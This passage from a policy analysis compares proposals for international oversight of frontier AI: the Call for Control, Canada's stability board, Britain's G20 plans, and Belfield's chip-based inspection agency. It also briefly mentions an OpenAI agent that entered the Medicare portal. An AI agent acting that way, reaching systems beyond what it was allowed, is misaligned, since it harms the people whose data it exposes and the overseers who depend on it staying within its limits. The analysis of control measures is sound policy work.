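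After each summit, the G7 Research Group in Toronto selects some of the leaders' pledges and gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. The average score shows whether members acted on their pledges, but it is weak evidence of whether those actions reduced any danger. Vague pledges are also the easiest to keep. At Evian, for example, the leaders asked finance ministers to "further discuss" AI, which a single meeting would satisfy.

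Bitter (2026), a researcher in the group, reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that 47% of the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis in 2025 were on digital subjects. The share was smaller at Evian, largely because the leaders made so many other commitments there. These figures measure how much attention the leaders gave to digital subjects, not whether they kept their commitments.

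Bitter adds that the leaders at Evian unanimously agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Four months later, the United States declined to join a G7 text on testing. Someone grading compliance could still give the United States partial credit for testing models domestically, but a common standard requires the participation of at least one other government.

### How a voluntary promise can become law

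The Seoul commitments have had their clearest effect through legislation in places that could enforce it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally, and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Most large developers had already written frameworks, which probably made the requirement easier to accept.

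The Californian rule also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can be fined for training past a precise threshold at which it committed to stop, but not if it said only that it "may consider" stopping. The law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation, and a $1 million fine is small for a company that spends billions on computing. The EU's approach is better at discouraging vague commitments because its code sets criteria for their content.

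Non-binding texts also create working contacts, which officials can use whether or not a treaty exists. On 12 November 2026, three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore sharing AI testing methods and knowledge of the risks of advanced systems. They also planned to look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

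The Seoul record also helps explain why such texts fail. Companies mostly kept their promise to publish safety frameworks, which had a deadline and anyone could check. The promise to stop a dangerous model had no inspector and, in most frameworks, no precise trigger, so outsiders could hardly tell if a company broke it. Governments also fell short of their own goal of producing proposals on thresholds by the Paris summit. A text also has little effect on governments that don't join it, and the United States has stayed out of several recent ones.

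### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Several governments want a permanent body that could follow up on unkept promises. The table compares their plans with an academic design from Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge and with the current American approach.

| Proposal | Who would join | What it could inspect | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution in the Call for Control | UN member states | Undecided; the text mentions "verification" | Undecided; states would meet if a model crossed a threshold |
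| Canada's technology stability board | Undecided; Canada has raised AI safety with G7 and G20 ministers | Models before release | Undecided |
| Britain's G20 plan | G20 members | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Belfield's International AI Agency | States that regulate frontier developers | National rules and, later, data centres | Loss of access to advanced chips |
| American voluntary framework | Companies that agree to take part | Models that developers submit | No penalty in the framework, though Washington can impose export controls |

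The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 supporters. Two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so the Call launched with the support of 20 countries and the Commission. The day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because another had joined or because the count included Finland twice. By 22 October, 30 countries and the Commission supported the text, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026).

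The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators, which is odd because only a government can make testing mandatory for an unwilling company. They also ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to trusted evaluation. They invite UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. As the Hindustan Times noted, the text is not binding and specifies no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate nearly all the important terms.

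Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, but reporting works badly when that country or a close ally holds a veto, as the United States and China do. Neither had signed at the launch, nor had France, Britain, Japan or India.

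Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026), though attending does not mean endorsing the Call. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most practical suggestion: a pilot in which interested countries would securely share reports of AI failures and near misses, much as airlines study near misses to prevent crashes. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that he wanted to learn what works before building a wider scheme. Thirty governments could start this without American permission, but they would still depend on developers to report what happens inside their laboratories.

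Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, wanted to open the network of AI evaluation institutes to every willing country. He also argued for mutual recognition, under which one country would accept another's safety evaluation. This could give companies a reason to cooperate, because one test would replace many. But it would require governments to trust each other's testers, and the network's first exercise showed that competent teams can get different scores from the same model.

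The meeting left the harder work to experts from interested states, who are to consider how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. EU ministers added to the pressure on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement, and his government had proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The evaluator proposal is more precise than anything in the Call, but most of those laboratories are outside the EU.

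Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a global agreement would waste time because negotiations would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions. Existing law could do more after cases like the Medicare breach. But its strength depends on the government enforcing it, and Spielkamp's plan needs the cooperation of an American administration that has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax.

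In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff answers the complaint about slowness with two examples. Governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and in 1989 they set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. The task force is an especially useful example because it has influence without a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat business with those countries more warily.

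However, the United States helped found both organisations. The article's third example, the 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax, lost American support when Trump returned to office. Governments can evidently build an institution quickly when the United States wants it, but the United States can withdraw just as quickly.

### Canada's stability board and Britain's G20 plans

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a body for AI like the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate national financial authorities and the organisations that write international standards. Its members include the United States and China. It can't fine a bank or order a government to change a law. Members review one another's progress, and national supervisors, which can fine banks, apply the standards at home.

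Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described a more ambitious organisation in September. His "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release to see whether they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to The Canadian Press. The Financial Stability Board doesn't examine individual banks, so this board would need its own testers or have to rely on the national institutes. Britain's institute has the most experience, but it has already lost access to American models once.

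The comparison with finance is also weak because nearly every country has a bank supervisor, while many have no equivalent for AI. In August, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance ministers and central bankers that many countries had no protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models, according to *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks* (Dayanc, 2026). A board that coordinated national authorities would first have to persuade some members to create them. That might be a worthwhile early task, and it would be less contentious than inspecting OpenAI.

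On 3 December, Solomon said that Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly" but did not confirm that the board would exist. He told Global News only that Canada was working with its allies. A board made up only of allies would lose the main advantage of its model, which is that it brings rivals together.

Britain will have a chance to bring rivals together when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that AI laboratories were a "multiplier of risk" and offered Britain as an honest broker between competing national interests. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, hoped the presidency would help produce an "architecture of principles" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Narayan also called testing "good but clearly insufficient". Such principles would add little to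 what governments signed at Bletchley unless they came with a timetable or named officials to carry them out.

Norway, one of the Call's two leaders, is not a G20 member, so the British–Norwegian agreement of November has some value as a link between the Call and the G20. But the White House has reportedly warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Britain may therefore have to choose between a weak text with American support and a stronger one that only some members sign.

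### Institutions modelled on nuclear control

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes in more detail what a body with real powers might look like. The scheme is based on computing power, because training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. It starts with national rules that would require developers to notify their government before any training run above about 10²⁶ FLOPs, protect the model from theft and submit it to independent tests. Governments would use computing power as a proxy for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after training, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

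An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules and monitor whether countries followed them. Its inspectors could do this without reading a company's code, for example by sending a mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip in a data centre. If the chip failed to answer in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the inspector would learn nothing else about its work.

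A separate agreement on chips, which Belfield models on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would provide the penalty. Countries without rules certified by the agency could not import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that it was where its owner said. Belfield argues that this is more practical than it sounds, because many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. The sensitive goods on nuclear control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

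This is the only proposal in the table with a serious consequence for a breach, but its design assumes that better models will keep requiring more computing power. Belfield concedes that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one. An inspector who counted chips might spot a secret training run but would have missed the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI had already trained it. The agency also could not recall an open-weight model after its release.

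The politics may be harder still. American export controls already give the United States much of the power over chips that the agreement would hand to an international agency, and the United States would have to let that agency inspect American companies. The November chip rule adds to the difficulty because it made no exception for Singapore. If countries expect restrictions whether or not they cooperate, the promise of chips gives them much less reason to do so. China also has its own chip makers, so denying it imports would slow its developers without stopping them.

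Belfield expected the agency to take years or decades and wanted governments to build it in stages. They would first run joint tests, then develop the network of institutes, agree on safeguards at the AI summits, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. The institutes have completed the first stage and made some progress on the second. The third, agreeing on safeguards, ran into trouble almost at once, when the Paris summit of 2025 moved away from safety. The Call's signatories now propose to pursue safeguards through the UN, where more countries may be willing to discuss them, but they will face the same two powers there.

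### The American preference for voluntary arrangements

The Trump administration's main argument against binding rules is competition with China, and its executive order of June 2026 left testing voluntary. The voluntary approach has some practical merit. Companies can try different safety methods before a law requires one of them, and a voluntary scheme can start within weeks. An international inspectorate would also raise the risk of theft.

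Voluntary cooperation, which American officials recommend to the G20, works better for the US government than it would for others, partly because Washington can also compel companies to cooperate. Anthropic made its promises on testing while the government was deciding whether to lift its export order. A foreign government that asks for the same help can offer a market or skilled testers, but it can't shut off the company's product worldwide.

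A body without the United States could still write testing standards, collect incident reports and examine open-weight models. It could also gain some leverage if its members required models to pass a test before being sold. Companies would have a reason to comply if the members formed a large enough market, and the EU already imposes duties on companies that sell powerful models there. But Washington might forbid developers to share their models with the testers, as it might in response to a British testing law.

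Domestic pressure may also change American policy. Ahmed reports that both Democrats and Republicans have called for legislation to regulate AI laboratories, and California law already binds the largest developers. If Congress required testing before release, allied governments could negotiate for access to the results or to test alongside the Americans. That would be a much smaller request than asking Washington to accept an inspectorate of its own companies, because the testing system would already exist.
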